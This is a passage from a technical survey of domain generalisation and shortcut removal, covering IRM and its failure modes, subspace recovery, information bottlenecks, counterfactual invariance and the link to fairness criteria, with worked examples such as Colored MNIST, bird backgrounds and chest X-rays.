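Unlike balancing and shortcut removal, domain generalisation does not use labels for the shortcut, so it must rely on differences between the training domains. Critics argue that a realistic number of domains rarely provides enough information.

### A shortcut that never varies

Suppose colour agreed with the label in 85% of the images in both training domains of Colored MNIST, and shape in 75%. These data don't show which feature will remain reliable in the next domain. Colour may be the shortcut, with its agreement falling to 10%, or colour may stay reliable while shape fails, perhaps because the next group of writers forms its digits differently. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases and so returns the same predictor, which will fail in one case if it follows colour and in the other if it follows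 shape. More images do not help, and neither do more domains with the same 85%. *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) calls features "spurious invariant features" if they are stable in every domain seen so far but change in a new one.

The original rates of 80% and 90% do provide evidence against relying on colour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They proved that for any two domains with different colour rates, only two predictors satisfy the exact IRM condition: the one based on shape, and one that gives the same output for every image. The difference between the rates also has to be large enough to detect. Distinguishing 80% from 90% by two standard errors takes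 about 100 images per domain, while distinguishing 85% from 86% takes about 10,000.

Even a clear difference between training domains is informative about new domains only if the new ones vary in the same way. Kamath and colleagues describe each domain by a parameter θ, such as the colour rate. If the probabilities of inputs and labels are continuous in θ, a relation can hold over an interval of training domains and break outside it. If they are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, this cannot happen. An analytic function that is not constant takes the same value at two randomly chosen points with probability zero. With finitely many possible inputs, almost any two domains are then enough to reveal every unstable relation. This result depends on the assumption that the probabilities are analytic, which the training domains cannot confirm.

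### Counting domains

Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model with many. A label y of +1 or −1 produces stable features with mean yμ_c and spurious features with mean yμₑ, where μₑ depends on the domain. Both sets of features have Gaussian noise, and a fixed function mixes them into the observed input. The learner has unlimited data from each domain, so any failure comes from the objective or from the domains.

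Suppose there is one stable feature with mean 1 and two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1. The table gives the means of the spurious features for label +1.

| Domain | First spurious feature | Second spurious feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second training domain | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New domain | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each spurious feature varies between the training domains, but their sum does not. The best coefficient on the sum is 3 in both domains, so a classifier that uses it satisfies the IRM condition. Using the sum and the stable feature together gives 99% accuracy in training, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone, so IRM selects the classifier that uses both. That classifier is about 7% accurate in the new domain.

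The general proof uses the same idea. With dₑ spurious features, a learner can look for a combination of them whose best coefficient is the same in every domain. Each domain adds one equation, and the combination has dₑ adjustable numbers. If there are at most dₑ domains and the means are linearly independent, a solution exists, and using it lowers the training risk. With more than dₑ domains, no such combination remains except by rare coincidence, and IRM finds the best predictor based on the stable features. With 100 spurious features, IRM would therefore need 101 domains.

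Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, replied that IRM leaves some of the information in the domains unused. They kept the linear version of the model but replaced IRM with direct calculations. One of their algorithms, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

1. Compute the average input with label +1 in each domain.
2. Find the directions along which these averages differ. Only spurious features have means that change, so these directions are spurious.
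3. Remove those directions and train an ordinary linear classifier on the rest.

In the example, the two averages differ by (1, −1) in the spurious features. ISR-Mean removes that direction but keeps the sum of the spurious features, so it fails as IRM does. It also needs dₑ + 1 domains, but it avoids IRM's difficult optimisation problem.

Their other algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two domains. It subtracts the covariance matrix of the inputs labelled +1 in one domain from the matrix in the other. If the noise in the spurious features has variance σ₁² in one domain and σ₂² in the other, the difference is

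Σ₁ − Σ₂ = (σ₁² − σ₂²) · BBᵀ

where B is the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the input. The stable features cancel, and every direction that remains is spurious. The added assumption is that the spurious features are noisier in one domain than in the other while the noise in the stable features stays the same. If the variances were 1 and 4, ISR-Cov would find both spurious directions from two domains, although IRM could still fail. When the variances are equal, as in the table, the sum behaves exactly like a stable feature in both training domains, and no algorithm could tell them apart.

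Extra classes can also reduce the number of domains needed. If the spurious means differ freely between k classes, Wang and colleagues' method needs only dₑ/k + 1 domains, rounded up, so 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes would require 11 domains. All these counts assume that the input is a linear mixture of the features. For images, Wang and colleagues apply the method to the features of a trained network and report better worst-group accuracy, but the guarantee no longer holds.

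### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the inputs are a nonlinear mixture of stable and spurious features, a network can nearly satisfy the IRM penalty and still rely on the spurious ones. To construct such a network, they draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training domain, large enough to hold almost all of that domain's examples. The representation outputs only the stable features inside the balls but adds the spurious features outside them, where the predictor uses the coefficients that ERM would choose.

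The penalty hardly registers the part outside the balls, because in high dimensions almost no training examples fall there. The fraction is at most

p = exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε = 1.5, p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the penalty shrinks with p². A new domain whose average lies far enough from all the balls has nearly all its examples outside them, so the predictor treats them as ERM would. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong on more than 97% of examples, apart from a small correction.

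The argument also covers REx and similar objectives. The construction would fail if the training domains were so varied that the balls covered every plausible new domain, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should then do well too. They prove that a bad predictor exists and that the objective hardly penalises it, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network trained in the usual way might well continue to ignore the spurious features outside the balls, since nothing in training rewards using them there, but that would be due to the network and its training rather than to IRM.

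### The gap between IRM and its penalty

The results so far concern IRM's goal, but Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem in IRMv1, the version that people train. IRM's exact condition compares the classifier with every other function of the features. IRMv1's penalty compares it only with rescaled versions of itself, so more predictors pass.

In their two-bit example, shape disagrees with the label at a fixed rate α and colour at a rate β that depends on the domain. Labels are +1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error. Let a be the predictor's output when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b its output when shape indicates +1 and colour −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. The penalty is zero in a domain when the average of the squared output equals the average of the output times the label. Written out, this condition is linear in β, so a predictor that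 meets it at two values of β meets it at all of them. It then requires

(b − a) · [(1 − 2α)(a + b) − 1] = 0

together with (1 − α)a² + αb² = (1 − α)a − αb. The first equation holds if a = b, which means ignoring colour, but also if a + b = 1/(1 − 2α). For α = 0.1, the second possibility gives a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, a predictor that uses colour and has no penalty in any domain. For α = 0.25, the rate in the original Colored MNIST, the two equations have no real solution with a + b = 2, so the problem does not arise. It appears when shape is wrong less than about 15% of the time.

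Kamath and colleagues trained on domains where colour agreed with the label in 80% and 75% of cases, with α = 0.1. The table gives the expected losses.

| Predictor | Colour agrees in 80% | Colour agrees in 75% | Colour agrees in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects the predictor that uses colour because that predictor has a lower training loss, and the result depends on colour more than ERM does. Raising λ increases this dependence, and adding training domains with similar colour rates does not change which predictor is selected. However, the dependence affects only confidence. All three predictors predict the label that shape indicates whenever shape and colour disagree, so they are right 90% of the time in every domain. When Kamath and colleagues trained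 neural networks in this setting, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

The false solution has different risks (expected losses) in the two training domains, so requiring equal risks could rule it out. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses this case by adding that condition, which comes from V-REx, to IRMv1. A predictor that uses only shape satisfies both conditions, while the false solution satisfies only IRMv1's. This remedy assumes, as V-REx does, that the right predictor has the same risk in every domain.

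Exact conditions also fail in finite samples. Kamath and colleagues took three domains from which IRM could learn the shape predictor and shifted the rates by up to half a percentage point, as sampling error might. When they enforced the penalty exactly, the only predictor that satisfied it was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

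### Networks that fit every training example

In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that fitting the training data perfectly can make invariance unattainable, even when two domains contain enough information to find the stable features. Their model has one stable direction μ_c and one spurious direction μ_s, and the average input for label y is y(μ_c + θμ_s), where θ differs between the two domains. The classifier is linear, with more input dimensions than training examples.

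The proof first reduces the classifier to what is, in effect, a weighted sum of training examples. This works because the learner is not given μ_c or μ_s, and in very high dimensions any part of its weight vector that is not a combination of training examples is almost certainly unrelated to both. Suppose θ is 1 in the first domain and 0 in the second. The classifier's spurious part is then proportional to the total weight on the first domain's examples, so invariance requires that total to be near zero. But high-dimensional examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so the classifier can fit an example with a clear margin only by giving weight to that example. Fitting the whole first domain therefore pushes the total too far above zero for the classifier to be invariant.

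Wald and colleagues show that there are settings where, with 99% probability, any classifier that separates the training data by a minimum margin has an error of at least 50% for some θ between −1 and 1. A classifier that fits the data and ignores the spurious direction exists, but no algorithm can reliably find it from the training examples. The theorem applies only if the second domain has θ near or above zero or the first domain is much larger. If the domains are similar in size, the spurious signal must also be considerably stronger than the stable one.

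They train one classifier per domain on half the data, then use the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, subject to an invariance condition. If θ is 1 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second, the second classifier minus half the first has no spurious part. Fitting only two weights leaves little room to overfit, so the invariance condition still constrains the result. The guarantee assumes that θ differs between the domains by more than a fixed amount, and that both signals are strong enough for the sample size.

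In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx, MMD, CORAL and group DRO all improved on ERM when the input had few dimensions. As the dimension grew, they fitted the training data perfectly and no longer beat ERM, while the two-stage method still did. Wald and colleagues also tested a fairness penalty on the edited bird photographs, using a linear classifier on random features from a pretrained network. The penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit every image. The two-stage version reduced the difference in missed detections between backgrounds by about 20% on average, whatever the number of features. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but it agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needs strong regularisation or early stopping.

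### When the stable features determine the label

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) noticed that IRM tends to fail when the stable features contain everything the input reveals about the label. This is usually the case when people label clear photographs of animals by looking at the animal.

Suppose the label equals a stable feature that is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature, also 0 or 1, agrees with it in 90% of cases in one domain and 80% in another. Consider the classifier that predicts 1 when

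stable + 0.5 × spurious ≥ 0.75

The classifier is right on all four combinations of the features, so its error is zero in every domain, however many there are. With classification error as the loss, it satisfies the IRM condition because no other classifier could do better in any of them. It fails only when the spurious feature takes a new value. If the spurious feature rises to 2, say because the grass is greener than in any training image, the classifier predicts 1 even when the stable feature is 0.

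Ahuja and colleagues prove that if every combination of stable and spurious values occurs in training, both ERM and IRM generalise in this setting. If the spurious features can take new values, both fail. If the stable features can take new values too, no algorithm is guaranteed to generalise, because several boundaries separate the training classes equally well and a new domain can contain examples that lie between them.

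To rule out the classifier in the example, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a preference for representations that carry as little information as possible while still predicting the label. When the two features agree 90% of the time, they carry 1.47 bits together, while the stable feature alone carries 1 bit. Both representations give zero error, so the bottleneck selects the stable feature alone. In practice, their method adds a term to the IRMv1 objective that penalises variance in the network's output.

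Their theorem assumes that the stable features separate the classes with a gap, apart from label noise at a constant rate, and that the range of these features in training covers their range in new domains. It also assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the stable ones plus independent noise. Under these conditions, even ERM with the bottleneck succeeds without comparing domains, because the preference for low information rules out the spurious features instead.

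That preference can also favour a spurious feature. Suppose the label depends on whether two stable bits differ, with some noise, and a single spurious bit copies the label more accurately. The spurious bit carries less information than the two stable ones, so the bottleneck favours it, and only the IRM condition can exclude it. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly make a related assumption that, given the label, the stable features are less variable than the spurious ones. In the worked case with 85% agreement in both domains, this criterion selects colour, the spurious feature, because colour has 0.61 bits of uncertainty given the label and shape has 0.81.

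### The linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) checks such claims on three small problems: a regression from causes and effects, a "cows and camels" task in which the stable features determine the label, and a task in which the stable features separate the classes less widely than the spurious ones. Each problem has five stable and five spurious dimensions by default, and the test shuffles the spurious features between examples so that only a predictor that ignores them does well. A second version of each problem rotates the inputs so that no single coordinate is stable. Using three domains, Aubin and colleagues tried ERM, IRMv1, the AND-mask and a gradient-variance penalty. Only IRMv1 and the AND-mask came close to the best possible error on the regression, and no method did on the other two problems.

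Ahuja and colleagues repeated the tests with the information bottleneck. The table gives classification errors for the unrotated versions.

| Problem | Domains | ERM | IRM | ERM and bottleneck | IRM and bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Small margin | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Small margin | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

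The small-margin problem closely resembles Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, which predicts that five spurious dimensions require six domains. IRM's error does fall sharply at six domains, although it varied by 18 points between runs. On cows and camels, the bottleneck helps, as the theory predicts. Combining it with IRM worked with three domains but mostly failed with six, so the combination is hard to tune. Cows and camels also tests optimisation as much as invariance, because Aubin and colleagues made the animal features a hundred times smaller than the background, and a classifier needs very large weights to use them.

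### Splitting the features by conditional independence

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, rely instead on the stable and spurious features being independent once the label is known. This holds if the stable features cause the label and the label causes the spurious ones, or if the label causes both separately. They train two feature extractors, penalise any dependence between the extractors' outputs among examples with the same label, and require the two together to predict the label well in each domain. The final classifier uses only one extractor's output.

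They tested this on a regression with two domains, one cause of the label and one effect. The ideal weights are close to 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect. IRM learned 0.28 and 0.71, almost the same as ERM, while their method learned 1.01 and 0.06. On Colored MNIST, with settings chosen using the training domains, their method's accuracy in the worst held-out domain was 45%, well above the 10% for ERM and IRM but still below random guessing. Choosing the settings using the test domain raised it to 66%.

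The method assumes one of those causal graphs, no accidental independences, and extractors that together recover all the hidden features. Even under these assumptions, independence is symmetric, so the condition would still hold if the extractors swapped roles and the final classifier received colour. The training loss therefore has to determine which extractor feeds the classifier, and in the two original training domains of Colored MNIST, colour gives the lower loss. The theorem in the paper omits this ambiguity.

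### Enough information, but too much computation

Even when the domains identify the stable features, finding them may take too long. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied linear prediction from measured variables. They proved that, given the exact covariances in two domains, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same nonzero best linear predictor in both. A fast general method for this problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

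The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical clauses with three terms each. Gu and colleagues turn any such list into a pair of covariance matrices with exactly as many stable sets as the list has solutions. An algorithm that found stable sets quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

The problem remains hard even when the answer is identifiable, which here means that including any variable correlated with the noise in Y makes the best predictor differ between domains. It is also hard when each variable is correlated with only a few others, and when every unstable set differs clearly between domains. The exhaustive search in invariant causal prediction is therefore partly due to the difficulty of the problem itself. But this result concerns the worst case, and particular problems may be easy. Subspace recovery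 avoids the search because its assumptions allow the spurious directions to be detected from averages and covariances.

Gu and colleagues propose a compromise:

minimise (average squared error over the domains) + γ · Σⱼ w_k(j) · |βⱼ|

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of variable j, and w_k(j) bounds how much predictions change between domains when the model includes that variable. A larger k makes the search for such changes more thorough but slower. A small k is enough under the added assumption that the variables depend on one another in a simple enough way. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary least squares, and a large γ gives the stable predictor. Values in between suit users who expect moderate shifts.

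### What a hospital would have to know

A team with X-rays from five hospitals may want a guarantee that its model will work at a sixth. The counts above depend on how many independent ways the shortcuts can vary, such as the scanner, the markers on the film and the position of the patient. The team cannot determine this number from the images. It can check whether a suspected shortcut's relationship to the disease varies between hospitals only if it has labels for that shortcut, and with those labels it could remove the shortcut directly.

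The team would also need to know which relation stays fixed across hospitals. IRM requires the probability of disease given the stable features to be the same everywhere. If the disease produces the features, that probability changes with how common the disease is, as it did for the birds when waterbirds became rare. IRM would then discard the correct feature. Subspace recovery compares X-rays within each diagnosis, so differences in prevalence do not affect the recovery step. However, it requires diseased lungs to look the same on average in every hospital, which would not be true if one hospital saw more advanced cases.

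Finally, the team would need to know that the sixth hospital differs from the other five only in ways that those five already differ from one another. If all five use the same brand of scanner and the sixth does not, comparing the five will not show which features depend on the scanner, just as comparing the two domains could not show that colour was unstable when it agreed with the label in 85% of images in both.

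## Which independence condition removes the shortcut without losing accuracy?

A team that has labels for a shortcut still has to choose which independence condition the predictor should meet, because the possible conditions conflict when the label Y and the shortcut V are correlated. The marginal condition, f(X) ⊥ V, requires predictions to be independent of the shortcut in the unweighted training data. The weighted condition, which underlies the penalty of Makar and colleagues, requires independence after weighting has removed the correlation between Y and V. The conditional condition, f(X) ⊥ V given Y, requires independence among examples with the same label.

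### A 60% limit on accuracy

In the running example, the two bird types are equally common, as are the two backgrounds, and the bird type matches the background in 90% of images. Waterbirds therefore make up 90% of the images with water and 10% of those with land. A network that recognises every bird and every background, but has to meet the marginal condition, must label the same fraction q of images "waterbird" on both backgrounds.

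Let q lie between 10% and 90%. On water, the network labels too few images "waterbird" and gets at least 0.9 − q of them wrong. On land it labels too many, and gets at least q − 0.1 wrong. The average error is at least

½ · [(0.9 − q) + (q − 0.1)] = 0.4

so accuracy cannot exceed 60%, whatever the value of q. Values outside this range do worse.

The limit comes from the 80-point gap between 90% and 10%, and it applies to any method. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states the general rule that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the gap, so at least 40% here. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a related lower bound on the two groups' joint error.

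Reaching 60% accuracy also requires the network to use the background. With q at 50%, the best network labels every bird in an unusual place correctly and mislabels four in nine of the birds in their usual place. If bird and background agreed in only 10% of images, its accuracy would rise to 96%. The marginal condition has reversed the network's dependence on the background. A network that used only the bird could meet the condition only by giving the same distribution of answers for both kinds of bird, which would make it 50% accurate.

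Weighting removes the limit on accuracy because it makes waterbirds count for half of the images on each background. Conditioning on the label Y also removes it, because a perfect detector makes the same prediction for all waterbirds on every background.

| Condition | Images a perfect detector labels "waterbird" | Does it pass? | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 90% on water, 10% on land | No | 60% |
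| Weighted | 50% on water, 50% on land | Yes | 100% |
| Conditional | All waterbirds and no landbirds, on either background | Yes | 100% |

### Counterfactual invariance

These conditions all describe distributions, but people usually care about single cases: if the same bird had stood in front of another background, the prediction should not change. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a definition. Let X(v) be the input that would have occurred if the shortcut had taken the value v and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to V if

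f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for all values v and v′

except in cases that have probability zero.

We can observe only one of X(v) and X(v′) for a photograph taken once, so we cannot tell from ordinary data whether a predictor is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what counterfactual invariance implies for observable data. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the part of the input that V does not affect, which corresponds to X* in the bird graph. Whether X* is independent of V depends on the causal graph, and they consider two.

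Their example of the anti-causal graph, where the label affects the input, is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, with the film's genre as V. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, should not change the predicted rating. Their example of the causal graph, where the input affects the label, is predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful, with the review's sentiment as V.

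In both graphs, the label and shortcut can be correlated because of confounding, as with the birds, or because of selection, where an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both its label and its shortcut. For example, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts rating within the dataset.

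Their main theorem lists the condition that every counterfactually invariant predictor must meet:

| Direction | Source of the correlation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label affects input | Confounding or selection | f(X) ⊥ V given Y |
| Input affects label | Confounding only | f(X) ⊥ V |
| Input affects label | Selection only, purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ V given Y |

"Purely spurious" means that once X* and V are known, the rest of the input adds no information about Y.

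The results follow from tracing the paths between V and X*. In the anti-causal graph, every path runs through Y, so holding Y fixed blocks it. In the causal graph with confounding, X* and the confounder both have arrows into Y. Two independent causes of the same effect can become correlated once the effect is held fixed. For example, among reviews that won votes, those judged by strict readers tend to be better written. Conditioning on Y would therefore create a correlation between X* and V. Selection on the label and V instead links X* to V through Y, and conditioning on Y removes that link.

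### The same correlation with the arrow reversed

The following example shows how the choice of independence condition depends on the graph. Suppose book reviews are always positive and have generous readers, while electronics reviews are always negative and have strict readers. The two kinds of review are equally common, and half of each kind are well written. The table gives the share of reviews that readers find helpful.

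| Sentiment (V) | Well written | Badly written | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Negative | 20% | 0% | 10% |

In the review example, label and shortcut agree in 90% of cases, as in the bird example, but the text affects the label and product type is a confounder. A predictor that relies on writing quality meets the marginal condition, because half the reviews of each sentiment are well written. It is right 60% of the time, which is the limit derived above. Imposing the marginal condition does not reduce accuracy here, since every counterfactually invariant predictor has to meet it.

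The other two conditions would rule this predictor out. Among helpful reviews, 56% of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are well written, so a conditional penalty would discourage the use of writing quality. After weighting, 28% of positive reviews and 72% of negative ones are well written, so a weighted penalty would discourage it too. The table of labels and shortcuts is the same as for the birds, so a team can choose the right condition only if it knows how the data arose.

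### What the conditions leave out

Even the right independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for removing the shortcut. A network could predict "waterbird" when a bird faces left on water or right on land, and "landbird" otherwise. If half the birds of each kind face each way on each background, the network makes each prediction half the time in every group. It then meets all three conditions, yet changing the background would reverse every prediction. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons for this problem. The first is that the condition constrains the distribution of predictions rather than individual cases, as in this example. The second is that the data may lack some values of V, or the graph may omit a common cause of V and the input. They regard the problem as a basic limit of observational data.

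Their paper also connects the definition to performance in new settings that have the same causal graph and label frequencies and differ only in the confounder or the selection rule. If the data are anti-causal, then among counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk in the new setting. For causal data, this result requires the correlation to be purely spurious and, if it comes from confounding, the effects of X* and the confounder on Y to be additive.

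Counterfactual invariance can remove accuracy that a user could safely have kept. Suppose the input is a single bit that equals 1 only when the label Y and the shortcut V are both 1. Because V affects the bit, an invariant predictor has to give the same answer for both values of the bit. But whenever the bit is 1, the label is also 1, in every setting. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance if the correlation is purely spurious and the data include enough combinations of label and shortcut.

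### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with either a marginal or a conditional MMD penalty on its predictions:

marginal: MMD(f(X) at V = 0, f(X) at V = 1)

conditional: the same comparison made separately for Y = 0 and Y = 1, then added up

In one experiment, they added an artificial shortcut to Amazon clothing reviews by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words such as "the". They chose reviews so that the suffix matched the rating in 30% of cases. The text expresses the rating, so the data are anti-causal. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted rating changed. With the conditional penalty, the rate fell to 1.4% with little loss of accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. The earlier calculation implies such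 a loss. At 30% agreement the gap between the groups is 40 points, so the marginal condition limits accuracy to 80%, or to 50% if the model ignores the suffix.

Another experiment used the sentiment of real reviews, as indicated by their star ratings, as the shortcut. The model predicted whether a review was helpful in the causal task and whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" in the anti-causal task. The task label and sentiment agreed in 30% of training cases. The researchers tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

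The penalty that matched the graph reduced the change in predictions on both tasks. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. The bird example suggests why. A model that recognises clothing has to offset the real difference between the groups to equalise its predictions across sentiments in the raw data, and it can do so by using sentiment in the opposite direction.

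The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed, though its accuracy was slightly lower on data like the training set. On the causal task, the model without a penalty did worse than chance when agreement rose from 30% to 80%. However, the researchers created the confounding themselves by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, so this test gives little evidence about whether people can identify the right graph in practice.

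Another experiment used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The task is anti-causal because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially with only a small loss in overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

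### Weighting or conditioning?

For anti-causal data, both the weighted marginal penalty and the conditional penalty are consistent with the graph, but the weighted version did better in the experiments of Makar and colleagues. On the chest X-rays, its AUROC was 0.75 under a shift, compared with 0.71 for the conditional version. Without a shift, the weighted version scored 0.85 and the conditional version 0.73.

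Makar and colleagues conjecture that small batches cause this, since the conditional penalty has to split each batch by label. With the X-ray data in the follow-up by Makar and D'Amour, about one batch in seven would contain no men with pneumonia, so the conditional penalty would have no one to compare the women with pneumonia against. The weighted penalty still compares all the men with all the women, although it relies heavily on the few men with pneumonia when they appear.

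Several other results support the conjecture, besides the low accuracy on bird images with batches of 16. The conditional version also did worse than the weighted one when bird and background were uncorrelated in training, where the weights make no difference. Makar and D'Amour found that MMD on the training X-rays predicted MMD on new X-rays poorly for the conditional version and more reliably for the weighted one. Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty worked well with batches of 1,024, in which even the smallest groups had about 150 examples at 30% agreement.

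But batch size probably explains only part of the difference. In the bird experiments, the conditional version's AUROC varied more than the weighted version's at every batch size. The comparison also changed both the penalty and the prediction loss. The weighted method weights both, whereas the conditional method uses the ordinary loss, which rewards the network for using the shortcut. Weighting during training helped most in Makar and colleagues' own tests, so some of the difference on correlated data may come from the loss. Testing a conditional penalty with a weighted loss would separate the two effects.

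Makar and D'Amour suggest training with the conditional penalty and comparing its value on training and validation data. If the two values differ widely, the weighted penalty is likely to be the better choice.

### The link to fairness criteria

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had already named these conditions. If V is a protected attribute such as sex, the marginal condition is demographic parity, also called independence, which requires the model to make positive predictions equally often for both groups. The conditional condition is equalised odds, or separation, which requires the same among people with the same true label. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if their value of the attribute had been different.

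Makar and D'Amour prove three results for the anti-causal graph. The first is that separation implies risk invariance. Let R(v, y) be the average loss for people with attribute v and label y. In any distribution P_t of the family, the risk is

Σ_y P(y) · [P_t(V=0 | y) · R(0, y) + P_t(V=1 | y) · R(1, y)]

Separation makes R(0, y) equal to R(1, y), so the terms that vary between distributions no longer matter. The optimal risk-invariant predictor provably satisfies separation. It also provably violates demographic parity whenever the label and attribute are correlated and its average prediction differs between the labels.

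This changes the usual argument about a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Separation generally lowers accuracy on the training distribution, where sex helps to predict the diagnosis, but it doesn't lower accuracy relative to the best predictor whose performance stays constant when that correlation changes. Demographic parity does lower accuracy by that standard. In the X-ray training data, a perfect pneumonia detector would flag 79% of the women and 5% of the men, which would violate parity.

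Makar and D'Amour measured robustness as the difference between a network's highest and lowest loss over six test distributions, and violations of the fairness criteria as differences in average predictions between the sexes. Networks with a more stable loss violated equalised odds less, but the same was not true of demographic parity. A network trained with an unweighted marginal penalty came closer to parity than one trained with the weighted penalty, but was less robust. It had learned to use sex in the opposite direction, as the bird example predicts. The weighted penalty did better on equalised odds than the conditional penalty, although only the conditional penalty targets that criterion directly. As before, each result comes from a single trained network.

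Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extended the argument to three sources of bias. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity under measurement error, where the attribute affects the recorded label but not the truth, as when police record one group's crimes more often. It is equivalent to equalised odds under selection on the label, where the label and the attribute together determine who enters the data. Under selection on the predictors, where the predictors and the attribute together determine who enters, it is equivalent to calibration, which means that a given prediction is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

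They tested this on the Adult income dataset by adding a simulated attribute and each kind of bias. The table gives the gaps between groups for a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

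The predictor in each row meets the matching criterion and fails the other two. Under measurement error, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% vs. 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% vs. 80.3%).

The equivalence is stronger than Veitch and colleagues' result, which proves only one direction. Anthis and Veitch prove both by assuming faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. The network that reacted to the direction a bird faced violates this assumption because its dependence on the background cancels out on average. A penalty could push a network towards such a cancellation, so passing the matching fairness test is weaker evidence that a network ignores the shortcut if it was trained to pass that test.

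### Invariance across domains

The same question arises in domain generalisation, where the domain E takes the place of the shortcut label. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, assume that an unlabelled factor V affects the input and shares a common cause with the label. They also assume that only the distribution of this common cause changes between domains. They prove that only three families of graph fit these assumptions, and that counterfactually invariant features φ(X) meet a different condition in each.

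| Graph | Example | Condition | Methods that aim for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | An eye disease and the room lighting both affect a retinal photograph | φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | Conditional matching |
| Confounded outcome | The text and the type of product affect votes on a review | φ(X) ⊥ E | Marginal matching, such as CORAL |
| Confounded descendant | Medical tests reflect both causes and effects of a disease | Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | ICP, IRM |

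This explains some of the disagreement between the training objectives described earlier. They target different kinds of stability, and each kind matches the real structure of only some problems. Wang and Veitch note that many benchmark tasks are anti-causal, while many of the methods tested on them do not enforce conditional independence. Even the right features do not always guarantee good predictions, because when the outcome is confounded, the relation between those features and the label may change from one domain to the next.

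They used the two-bit version of Colored MNIST to demonstrate the effect of a mismatch. Shape agreed with the label in 75% of cases in every domain, while colour agreed in 80% to 95% of cases in four training domains and 10% in the test domain. They also varied the share of positive labels between 10% and 90% across the training domains. When the label determined the shape, IRMv1 kept using colour. From the outputs they report, its test accuracy would be about 43%. A modified version weighted the examples to equalise label frequencies across domains. It ignored colour and reached the best possible accuracy of 75%.

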